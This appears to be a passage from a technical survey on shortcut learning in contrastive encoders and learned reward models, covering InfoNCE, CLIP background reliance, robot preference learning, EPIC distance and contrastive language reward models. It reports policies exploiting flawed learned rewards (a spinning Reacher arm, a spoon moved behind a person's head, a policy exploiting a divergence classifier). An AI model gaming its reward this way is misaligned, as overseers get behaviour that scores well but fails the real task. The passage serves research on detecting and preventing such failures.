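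With a very large number of negatives, the loss splits into two terms plus a constant. The first grows with the distance between the anchor and its positive, and is zero when their embeddings coincide. The second is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere of unit vectors. If several independent features generate each image, each drawn uniformly from a sphere of the same dimension, then an encoder that outputs only the first feature minimizes both terms, because it gives both versions of an image the same embedding and spreads different images evenly. An encoder that outputs only the second feature does equally well, so an encoder can minimize the loss whether it preserves or suppresses any given feature.

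The proof depends on the assumption that each feature alone can fill the sphere. A color feature with only ten values cannot do this. An encoder that kept only color could not distinguish two red images, so it could still lower its loss by learning shape. The theorem establishes that InfoNCE permits suppression, but not how often training leads to it.

Robinson and colleagues therefore trained 33 encoders on Trifeature, a set of 100,000 synthetic images that combine ten colors, ten shapes and ten textures. They switched off the color shifts and then fitted linear probes for each feature. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on color but more on shape and texture. Seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them followed the same pattern, with the digit as the easy feature. The researchers measured every encoder's loss at a temperature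 of 0.5, which probably biased the comparison toward encoders trained at or near that setting. Even so, a developer who selected encoders by that loss would have tended to pick ones that captured the harder features less well.

In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) later trained SimCLR on Trifeature at three temperatures. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

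| Probe accuracy (%) | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Texture | 91 | 99 | 92 |
| Shape | 66 | 81 | 44 |

### Harder negatives and implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, every encoder that minimizes the loss suppresses any feature shared by the anchor, the positive and all the negatives. This suggests steering training by choosing examples that share a feature. If an encoder already separates images by color, comparing red images only with other red images should force it to learn something else, though it may stop encoding color.

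They tested this by lowering the temperature and, separately, by sampling negatives that were more similar to the anchor. Both changes improved shape and texture but made color worse. Zhang and colleagues' results only partly match this, since color stayed at 100 percent throughout and shape was best at the middle temperature. Making the task harder therefore doesn't always lose the easy feature, but it doesn't reliably help the difficult one either.

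Robinson and colleagues propose a remedy called implicit feature modification, which changes the embeddings instead of the images. For each anchor, it finds the shift of length at most ε that raises the loss most. This shift moves each negative toward the anchor and the positive away from it, which replaces s⁺ with s⁺ − ε and each sᵢ⁻ with sᵢ⁻ + ε in the formula. In the earlier example, with a temperature of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the probability of the positive falls from 0.61 to 0.51 and the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.68. Training then minimizes the average of the ordinary loss and this harder one.

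Robinson and colleagues describe the shift as removing the features that the encoder currently uses. The shift also requires a wider margin between the positive and the negatives, so the loss still drives learning after an easy feature has nearly solved the task. On Trifeature, the method improved all three features at each temperature they tried. The gains on ordinary data were smaller. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, accuracy rose from 80.4 to 81.1 percent at the best ε. On lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.57 to 0.62.

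### Planting a competing feature

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other grew from 20 to 80. They trained an encoder on these images, then fitted a linear probe to recognize the small digit when it appeared alone.

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | Supervised training (%) | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 (%) | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 (%) | Untrained network (%) |
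|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

Probes recognized the large digit at least 97 percent of the time in every SimCLR run. The small digit was just as visible as before, but at the higher temperature the encoder was barely better at recognizing it than an untrained network.

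A more extreme test attached a random binary number to each picture as extra image channels. Both variations of a picture had the same number, which was unrelated to the content but helped to identify the picture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the photograph completely. Larger batches and other contrastive losses did not prevent this.

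This result resolves the doubt about Robinson and colleagues' assumption. A shortcut only has to distinguish the anchor's partner from the negatives in the batch, so it doesn't have to fill a sphere. Ten bits are enough to separate about a thousand images. The loss is then close to its minimum, and learning about the photograph would reduce it only a little further. Chen and colleagues estimate that learning 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images. The added bits did far less harm to a variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the whole image.

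Supervised training resisted the planted features in these experiments, but the comparison favors it. When Chen and colleagues overlaid digits on ImageNet photographs, they trained the supervised network on the object labels, while SimCLR had no labels to indicate that the object mattered more than the digit.

### Augmentations as feature dropout

Researchers had usually assumed that augmentations, the random crops and color shifts, help by making the encoder invariant to them. An encoder trained to match a photograph with a recolored copy, for example, would learn to ignore color. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Dropout*, argue that this explanation doesn't fit common practice. Many tasks, such as identifying a bird or judging the time of day, need color or brightness. Repeated brightness shifts eventually turn any image black or white, so an encoder fully invariant to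 them would have to give every image the same embedding. And developers who wanted invariance to color could convert every image to grayscale, but they generally don't.

An alternative explanation is that an augmentation works by sometimes making an easy feature, such as color, unreliable. The encoder can learn from color when it survives the augmentation but has to match the images by something else when it doesn't, so over many batches it can learn both.

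To test this, they used a viewmaker, a second network that learns to alter images to make the contrastive task as hard as possible, within a limit on the total change. Given photographs with digits pasted over them, the viewmaker often scribbled on the digits until they were unreadable. Even so, digit recognition accuracy rose from 86.7 percent with the standard augmentations to 94.3 percent with the viewmaker, and accuracy on the photographs rose from 58.8 to 69.3 percent. Digit recognition should have suffered if augmentations had to preserve whatever a later task needs. On photographs without digits, the standard augmentations were slightly better, at 86.2 percent compared with 84.5 percent, so the viewmaker's advantage came from handling the competition between features.

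When letters replaced the digits, however, the viewmaker improved letter recognition from 94.1 to 96.9 percent but lowered recognition of the photograph from 74.8 to 71.9 percent. In recordings of spoken digits, adding background noise reduced accuracy from 97.0 to 10.1 percent, about the level of guessing, with one standard set of augmentations, and from 92.4 to 60.8 percent with the viewmaker. Tamkin and colleagues also show that in a linear contrastive model, adding noise to the easiest feature to learn can speed up the learning of the others.

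Zhang and colleagues compared both remedies with plain SimCLR and with their own multistage method, which trains an encoder, clusters its embeddings, and trains the next encoder using only negatives from the anchor's own cluster. The method applies Robinson and colleagues' second theorem, and it avoids losing the easy features by joining the embeddings from every stage. They tested on the Trifeature dataset, on photographs of celebrities' faces, and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a handwritten digit attached as a fourth channel.

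| Probe accuracy (%) | Shape (Trifeature) | Color (Trifeature) | Smiling (faces) | Photograph (with digit) | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81 | 100 | 75 | 29 | 98 |
| Implicit feature modification | 99 | 100 | 70 | 11 | 99 |
| Feature dropout | 75 | 78 | 89 | 78 | 86 |
| Multistage | 100 | 100 | 79 | 87 | 99 |

Implicit feature modification nearly solved Trifeature but did not help with the photographs, where the digit was a much stronger shortcut. Feature dropout worked on the photographs but degraded the easy features. The multistage method did best overall, but it is the researchers' own method. It also combines three encoders trained for 200 rounds each, while the other two remedies each had 200 rounds in total.

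### CLIP and animal backgrounds

CLIP applies InfoNCE to images and captions. An image's positive is its own caption, and the negatives are the other captions in the batch. If images of polar bears nearly always contain snow, the snow helps the model pick the right caption even when the caption doesn't mention it.

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test set for measuring the effect. The researchers collected wildlife photographs, labeled the backgrounds by hand, and kept the classes where one CLIP model's accuracy changed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. CounterAnimal covers 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs in an easy group and 5,926 in a hard group. The CLIP model used to select the classes recognized 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 percent on grass.

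| Model | Training data | Easy group (%) | Hard group (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

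All 21 CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard group. Larger models and carefully filtered data reduced the drop, while more data of the same kind made little difference. The supervised models also lost accuracy, so some of the hard photographs may be difficult for any model, for instance because the animal blends into its surroundings. CLIP models lost more accuracy than supervised models of similar size, which is better evidence that they rely on backgrounds, but this gap is inflated because the photographs were chosen for a CLIP model's failures. If they had been chosen for a supervised model's failures, the supervised models might have dropped more.

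They also prove that the contrastive objective itself doesn't prevent the problem. Their setup has two classes, linear encoders, one reliable feature and one spurious feature that almost always agrees with the class. If the spurious feature is strong enough and less noisy than the reliable one, the trained model fails when the two features disagree. For example, suppose the reliable feature has strength 1 and noise 1, while the spurious feature has strength 2 and noise 0.5. For large samples, the theorem then implies accuracy of at least 98 percent when the features agree and at most 34 percent when they disagree, which is worse than guessing.

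To check this on real encoders, Wang and colleagues planted a shortcut in image-caption pairs. They put nine kinds of object on colored backgrounds, with each kind appearing on its own color 80 percent of the time, and fine-tuned pretrained CLIP models on the pairs. On test images with the colors reassigned, the CLIP loss gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Captions that named the background color as well as the object didn't help. The color still helps to match each picture with its caption, even when the caption names it separately from the object.

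Other tests place an object on different backgrounds or alter the background directly. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognized waterbirds 88.3 percent of the time over water and 70.1 percent over land. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to the background of photographs of loggerhead turtles. CLIP's accuracy fell by 54 points, compared with 74 for a supervised ResNet-50 and 31 for a supervised ViT-B/32, so contrastive training evidently isn't the only source of background shortcuts. Noise can also disrupt a network in other ways, so these drops may not be due entirely to reliance on the background.

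### Right for the wrong reason

A shortcut in a general-purpose encoder can affect every model built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts without starting from a suspected feature. Their method, BiLRP, breaks the similarity of two embeddings into contributions from pairs of regions in the two images, which shows why the images count as alike. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. A journal version appeared as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

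One test used PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections. A classifier on its embeddings had an overall balanced accuracy of 88.6 percent. It was right on every scan from the older collection, which contained no COVID-19 cases. On the newer, mixed collection, its balanced accuracy was 75.2 percent, and it wrongly flagged 40 percent of the scans from patients without COVID-19. In two example pairs of COVID-positive scans, BiLRP traced the similarity to text printed on the images.

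The shortcuts in general encoders depended on how their training formed pairs. CLIP matched garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photographs, and its accuracy on trucks fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent when Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every image. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, a related method, matched fish by the people holding them. On a rebalanced set of only photographs with people, accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 percent for SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 percent for Barlow Twins. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to cropping, because a person in the middle of a photograph tends to remain in both crops. Text and faces help CLIP because they often identify the right caption.

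Later work gives mixed evidence on whether CLIP is especially prone to shortcuts. *From What to How* (2025) traces CLIP's predictions to internal components and identifies more than 220 failure cases. CLIP resisted spurious visual features better than linear classifiers did, but did worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with text inside images. Some of the spurious features in that test were known artifacts of ImageNet, which may favor CLIP, much as CounterAnimal's selection counts against it.

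Researchers were still trying to remove background shortcuts in 2026. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) breaks the weights in CLIP's last four layers into 4,096 directions, uses a language model to judge which ones relate to background or location, and sets those to zero. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains encoders to ignore backgrounds. In a demanding test of these encoders, a classifier learns to distinguish two similar bird species from photographs in which each species has only one kind of background, then has to recognize them when the backgrounds change.

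### What carries over to rewards

These experiments tested general encoders, so they show that contrastively trained encoders can learn shortcuts, but not that any particular reward model uses one. The rule about pairs applies most directly to reward models. In a contrastive loss on preference data, length helps reduce the loss whenever preferred responses are similar in length and rejected ones differ from them. Augmentation is harder to apply, because recoloring a cow in an image doesn't change what the animal is, while shortening an answer may remove something that made it good.

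How well a reward head can correct for a shortcut depends on whether the embedding still contains the causal feature. Where accuracy on the photograph's class was at chance, a linear head on the frozen embedding could not recover the class, however good the preference data. CLIP may be a more hopeful case. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that CLIP was only about 42 percent accurate at telling spiders on a beach from crabs, but argues that CLIP's embeddings contain reliable features as well as shortcuts. If so, retraining only the last layer might be enough to shift weight from the shortcuts to the reliable features. A reward computed directly from CLIP's similarity to a text prompt has no such layer to retrain. It uses the same comparison that CounterAnimal tests, so a change of background could change the score even if the behavior stayed the same.

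The link to contrastive learning is weaker for most language reward models, whose encoders are first trained to predict text. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an autoencoder kept information that contrastive training had lost. This suggests that a generative objective may suppress less information, though they tested only images.

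## Robot experiments where the true reward is known

In simulated robot tasks, a formula defines the true reward, so researchers can check a reward model against correct scores, which don't exist when people supply the preferences. Researchers use the true reward to label preference pairs, train a reward model on those labels alone, and optimize a policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) against the learned reward. They then score the resulting behavior with the true reward.

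Researchers can also train a second policy directly on the true reward. This shows whether the task is solvable and provides a policy to compare with the one trained on the learned reward. If the reward model scores the policy with the lower true reward higher, the problem is in the reward model, not in the policy's training.

### Causal confusion

Robotics researchers call this kind of failure causal confusion. The term comes from work on imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's actions without any reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the dashboard is part of the network's input, the network can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule predicts the expert's braking well but fails on the road, because the light is an effect of braking.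 With the dashboard hidden, the network has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian ahead.

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to what the policy observed. In the video game Pong, this improved the policy's predictions of held-out expert actions but lowered its score when it played. To fix this, they trained one network on many random subsets of the inputs, then found the right subset by consulting the expert or running the policy with different subsets. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) says that causal confusion remains a hazard and that each known instance has needed either its own fix or burdensome questions to an expert.

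### Accurate reward models, failed policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues studied the same problem in rewards learned from preferences. They call a reward misidentified if it has a low error on test pairs but a policy that optimizes it does poorly on the true reward. In their Reacher task, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

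The 324 training trajectories came from an expert policy with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones, so their quality varied widely. Comparing every trajectory with every other gave 52,326 training pairs. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Task | Test accuracy (%) | Success, learned reward (%) | Success, true reward (%) |
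|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failed policy above the good one. In Reacher, it gave the failed policy 45.0 and the good one 3.4, while their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6. More data raised success in Feeding from 6 percent with 780 pairs to 60 percent with the full set, but success in Itch Scratching stayed at about 1 percent or lower. In HalfCheetah, a simpler running task, the policy trained on the largest dataset also did poorly. But the learned reward scored the good policy much higher, so comparing the policies showed that the problem was in the policy's training.

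When the Reacher arm is optimized against the learned reward model, it folds up and spins. The model had learned something about the task, since it ranked an ordinary folded arm below one that reached the target. But faster rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the model also learned a small positive weight for rotation speed. If that weight is 0.1 and training speeds stay below 5, rotation adds less than 0.5 to the score and rarely changes a ranking, but at a speed of 100 it adds 10.

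In Feeding, the robot moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where d is positive and −|d| equals −d. Tien and colleagues found that the model had learned something like −d. With the spoon 20 centimeters behind the mouth, −|d| is −20 but −d is +20, so the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves away.

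The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a causal feature, but the model used it incorrectly. Deleting the irrelevant inputs therefore did not help in Feeding, and an audit limited to suspected spurious features would miss the error. As in the two-weight example, the error arose because the training pairs contained too few cases in which the competing rules disagreed.

### What made the errors worse

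In Reacher, joint angles and velocities have no effect on the true reward. Tien and colleagues found that deleting these distractors greatly improved the policy, and that performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Enlarging the reward model had a less consistent effect. It steadily helped only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same amount of data, it helped at first, but further increases made the policy worse than with the smallest model.

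They simulated four kinds of imperfect annotator:

- one who chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities
- one who gave less weight to the early part of a trajectory
- one who skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor
- one who chose the wrong trajectory 10 percent of the time

Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. With the random chooser and the skipper, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. The random chooser mislabeled only about 3 percent of the pairs, and adding more of its labels seemed to make the policy worse. Noise and distractors together harmed the policies more than either did alone.

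Hiding causal features was even more harmful. In a Feeding experiment, the reward model's input left out what happened to the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded 4 percent of the time. When the input included this information, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent in the main comparison, so results for a single task varied widely between experiments. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed it.

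Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with every relevant variable visible, no distractors and perfect labels. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network received the variables needed to check these conditions but did not combine them correctly. Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input that directly indicated a successful scratch. A reward model can therefore rely on correlates instead of a causal feature simply because the causal feature is harder to compute.

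### Saliency maps

A gradient saliency map shows how much a small change in each input would change a model's output. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied these maps, and a version that blurs parts of an image, to reward models. A reward model for the video game Seaquest was most sensitive to the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. When they removed the display, the model's output became noisy. The model for Breakout was most sensitive to the ball instead, because that game updates its score display one step too late to be useful.

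In a simple grid world, a saliency map suggested that the learned reward ignored the state before each move. Michaud and colleagues then built test inputs by hand and found that the reward was high whenever no goal block was visible, even if the agent had not reached one. A policy trained on this reward still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, including in a new grid with two goals. The test inputs confirmed the hypothesis drawn from the map, but neither method predicted how a policy would behave. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) likewise treats saliency maps of policies as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

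Tien and colleagues added a second map, which shows how much each input varies over a trajectory. In Reacher, the gradient on rotation speed was small, and the spinning made sense only given how widely the speeds varied. In Feeding, the gradient on the spoon's position stayed positive throughout, when it should have changed sign at the mouth. But they made these maps from trajectories of the optimized policies, so the maps explain failures that had already happened. The small gradient on rotation speed might have looked harmless beforehand.

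### EPIC distance

Another way to audit a learned reward is to measure its distance from the true one. Raw differences are misleading because two different rewards can favor the same behavior. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behavior is best, and neither does adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, Φ is any bounded function of the state, and γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a long trajectory these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

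Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore put each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here a is the action, and the capital letters stand for random states and actions to average over. The two standard forms have some correlation ρ across a chosen set of steps, and the EPIC distance is

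D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Tien and colleagues computed it separately on the reward model's training distribution and on the steps that policies took during optimization.

| Reward model | Distance on training distribution | Distance during optimization |
|---|---|---|
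| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| All causal features visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Some causal features hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

On the training distribution, the larger network looks slightly better than the smaller one, but during optimization its reward is essentially uncorrelated with the true reward. Noisy labels reverse the order in the same way, though by only about 0.03 each time. The reward with hidden features is far from the true reward in both columns, so a test on the training distribution would have detected the problem.

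Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose:

loss ≤ 16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

K is large if the optimal policies often take steps that are rare in the chosen set, and the bound doesn't apply if they take a step missing from the set. Gleave and colleagues showed the danger with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps from a random policy and 0.00005 on steps from an expert, because those policies rarely or never went near that state. On steps from a mixture of the two policies, the distance was 0.397.

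*STARC* (2023) adds that EPIC's bound does not cover the loss that usually matters, which is the loss relative to all the reward a policy could have earned. Measuring a learned reward's error with EPIC also requires the true reward, so for a model trained on human choices, EPIC can only compare one learned reward with another.

### Measuring and penalizing the shift

To measure how far optimization had moved the policy from the reward model's training data, Tien and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence between the two distributions by training a classifier to tell them apart. Hiding causal features in Feeding raised the divergence from 4.7 to 45.7. Deleting distractors lowered it from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding. A policy can leave the training data and still behave well, so a high divergence suggests a problem but does not prove one.

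They then reduced the learned reward by a penalty for this divergence. The policies did even worse, apparently because they learned to exploit the classifier. Collecting new comparisons didn't solve the problem either. Over 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labeled pairs that included them, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policies remained poor.

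### Reward confusion in a fixed dataset

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) asked whether choosing comparisons more carefully would help when the trajectories are fixed. They built six small grid tasks with planted correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so calm water correlates with success. In the other three, the goal is usually in one place, the correct door is usually in the upper wall, or the key is usually yellow, but these patterns don't hold during testing. At most 10 percent of the trajectories were poor, to imitate settings where serious failures are too costly to collect.

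IMPEC uses a reward model that keeps a range of plausible values for each of its weights. IMPEC picks the trajectory whose place in a ranking would narrow those ranges most, then asks the annotator to compare it with others until its place is clear. The ranking also provides labels for pairs the annotator never compared, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

| Task | Planted correlate | Ordinary training (true return) | IMPEC (true return) | p-value |
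|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Calm water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Goal location | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | Key color | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | Door location | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

Five runs per task is modest evidence. Results under ordinary training vary widely because some runs learn the planted correlate and others don't, even on the same task. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary training six times. Choosing informative pairs without building a ranking also failed six times, so the choice of questions was not enough by itself. Ordinary training became as consistent as IMPEC only with 1,500 comparisons, while IMPEC used 300 questions.

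The method depends on the fixed dataset containing exceptions, such as a trajectory in which the agent stops away from the goal and the water settles. It also assumes fairly reliable annotators, because one wrong answer could misplace a trajectory and generate many wrong labels.

### Asking people for more than a choice

More recent work tries to separate correlated features by collecting a different kind of feedback. When someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm may also move away from a cup beside it, and the correction doesn't show which object mattered. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the objects instead. In simulation, none of the four models could separate the laptop from the cup using corrections to the arm, but one learned a reward close to the true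 one from edits to the scene. The researchers generated the corrections themselves, so we don't yet know how ordinary users would edit a scene.

The robot can also ask about features whose importance is unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the idea that people keep a feature steady across demonstrations if they are attending to it. A feature that varies widely may be unimportant, or the person may have been too busy to control it. The robot names such features in plain language and requests demonstrations that take them into account. The method assumes a known list of features and a reward that is a weighted sum of them.

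*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop." A language model marks which of 19 state variables are relevant to the instruction. Training then adds random noise to each of the other variables and penalizes any change in the reward, which discourages reliance on them. On a real robot arm, this cut the loss in true reward by 45 percent compared with a model that received the instruction only as an input. For clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant variable, but about a fifth of the variables it marked were irrelevant. Masking wouldn't correct the error in Feeding, because the language model would rightly mark the spoon's position as relevant.

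ReCouPLe applies language to preference pairs. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger," and turn it into a vector ψ with a frozen language model. They split the trajectory's embedding φ into a part along ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = ( φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖² ) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

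The reward has one share from φ∥ and another from φ⊥. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the φ∥ share, so the stated reason has to explain the choice. The stricter of two versions adds a term that pushes the φ⊥ shares to be equal for the two trajectories.

The encoder can't learn what "larger" looks like from the vector ψ alone. If the larger cube were red in every training pair, the encoder could satisfy the loss by placing redness along ψ. In the experiments, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, while the reason stayed the same, so size fits the reason in every task and neither color does.

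### From named variables to images

Most of the reward models in these experiments took a short list of named variables as input, such as joint speed or spoon position, so researchers could delete a distractor, add noise to it, or look up its gradient. An embedding from CLIP or a language model has no single number labeled "brightness" or "length," so these audits and remedies can't be applied to it directly. The failures might also be more or less severe when an encoder extracts the features.

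ReCouPLe provides a partial comparison. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues ran the cube tasks both with named variables and with camera images, from which a network learned its own embedding. They then swapped the cubes' colors. The table shows accuracy averaged over the tasks, using the stricter version of ReCouPLe.

| Input | Separate models, no reasons (%) | Shared model, no reasons (%) | ReCouPLe (%) |
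|---|---|---|---|
| Named variables, two tasks | 68.5 | 71.0 | 88.0 |
| Named variables, four tasks | 80.6 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| Images, two tasks | 38.9 | 42.0 | 84.7 |
| Images, four tasks | 32.3 | 70.5 | 98.5 |

The two-task rows use slightly different tasks, but the four-task rows use the same ones. With images, the separate models did much worse than guessing, which suggests they were following color. On the task of pulling the larger cube, accuracy fell from 86.7 percent with named variables to 5.3 percent with images. Reasons helped a shared model little when it read named variables from four tasks, but a great deal when it read images.

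Another image test used background color as the planted correlate. After the colors switched, separate models without reasons were right 23 and 11 percent of the time on two pushing tasks, while the less strict version of ReCouPLe was right 79 and 90 percent of the time. All of these experiments were simulated, and a program wrote the reasons using knowledge of the true reward. Human annotators may give vague or mistaken reasons.

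## Image and language reward models trained by contrast

For most text and image tasks, the true reward is unknown, so researchers have judged contrastively trained reward models by their accuracy on held-out choices and by the behavior they produce.

### Adding a contrastive loss to a language reward model

The reward model by Nath and colleagues trains on a sum of two losses:

L = L_pref + λ · L_C

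L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss. L_C is the contrastive loss on an anchor, a positive and a negative, and it compares the embeddings of single tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. For each preference pair, training pulls together the embeddings of two random tokens from the preferred response, and pushes apart those of another random token from the preferred response and one from the rejected response. A language model's embedding of a token reflects all the text before it, so the embedding of an unfinished good answer should come to resemble that of its ending. The idea comes from robotics, where the similarity between a robot's present state and a goal can be used to estimate how likely the robot is to reach it.

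The goal vector is the average last-token embedding of the preferred responses. The reward head produces the reward, and similarity to the goal vector is an extra signal for discarding or steering unfinished text.

For mathematics, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one. Adding the contrastive loss raised AUROC by about 0.05 on one of the two benchmarks that supplied the training problems and by 0.09 on the other. The average gain on five other benchmarks was 0.04. On Helpful-Harmless, a dataset of conversations, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 68.2 to 70.5 percent. They also used the goal vector to filter 50 attempts at each problem in the harder benchmark. Discarding attempts with a negative similarity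 to the goal removed about two thirds of them and raised the share of correct ones from 40 to 52 percent.

These gains are in accuracy, which doesn't measure reliance on spurious features. A reward model can rank solutions more accurately by using a trait that happens to accompany correct ones, and none of the main experiments tests for this by changing a response's style while holding its quality fixed. The mathematics pairs probably offered few such traits, because one model wrote both the correct and the incorrect solutions, but conversations offer more.

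### What the goal vector can pick up

Judging by the formulas, a trait can lower L_C if it stays constant within a response and differs between the two responses in a pair. Topic can't lower it much, because both responses answer the same prompt and so have much the same topic. If the embedding encodes only a trait that does meet both conditions, and points one way for every token of the preferred response and the opposite way for every token of the rejected one, the two cosines are 1 and −1 and L_C is 0.63, its minimum. If the embeddings are all at right angles, L_C is 1.39.

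Encoding a trait can lower the contrastive loss, L_C, even when the trait is uncorrelated with preference. Suppose the preferred response has bullet points in half the pairs and the rejected response has them in the other half. On average, giving bullet points weight in the reward head does not lower the Bradley-Terry loss. Encoding them in the embedding still lowers L_C, because in every pair they help identify which tokens come from the same response. The contrastive loss may therefore add stylistic information to the embedding that the Bradley-Terry loss alone would not. A reward head can learn to ignore this information, but a similarity to a fixed goal vector has no weights to adjust.

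Length is probably less exposed to this than format or tone, since a token in the middle of a response contains little information about how much text will follow. Length could still affect the goal vector, because that vector uses last tokens.

The goal vector also includes any trait common among preferred responses, even one nearly as common among rejected ones. For example, in an embedding with two axes, quality and style, the goal vector might be (0.4, 0.8), with a good answer in a plain style at (0.9, 0.1) and a poor answer in the usual style at (0.1, 0.9).

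Suppose the average rejected response is (0.1, 0.6), and preferred responses average 0.3 higher in quality but only 0.2 higher in style. A Bradley-Terry head that starts at zero takes its first step along this difference, (0.3, 0.2), and that direction gives a different ranking.

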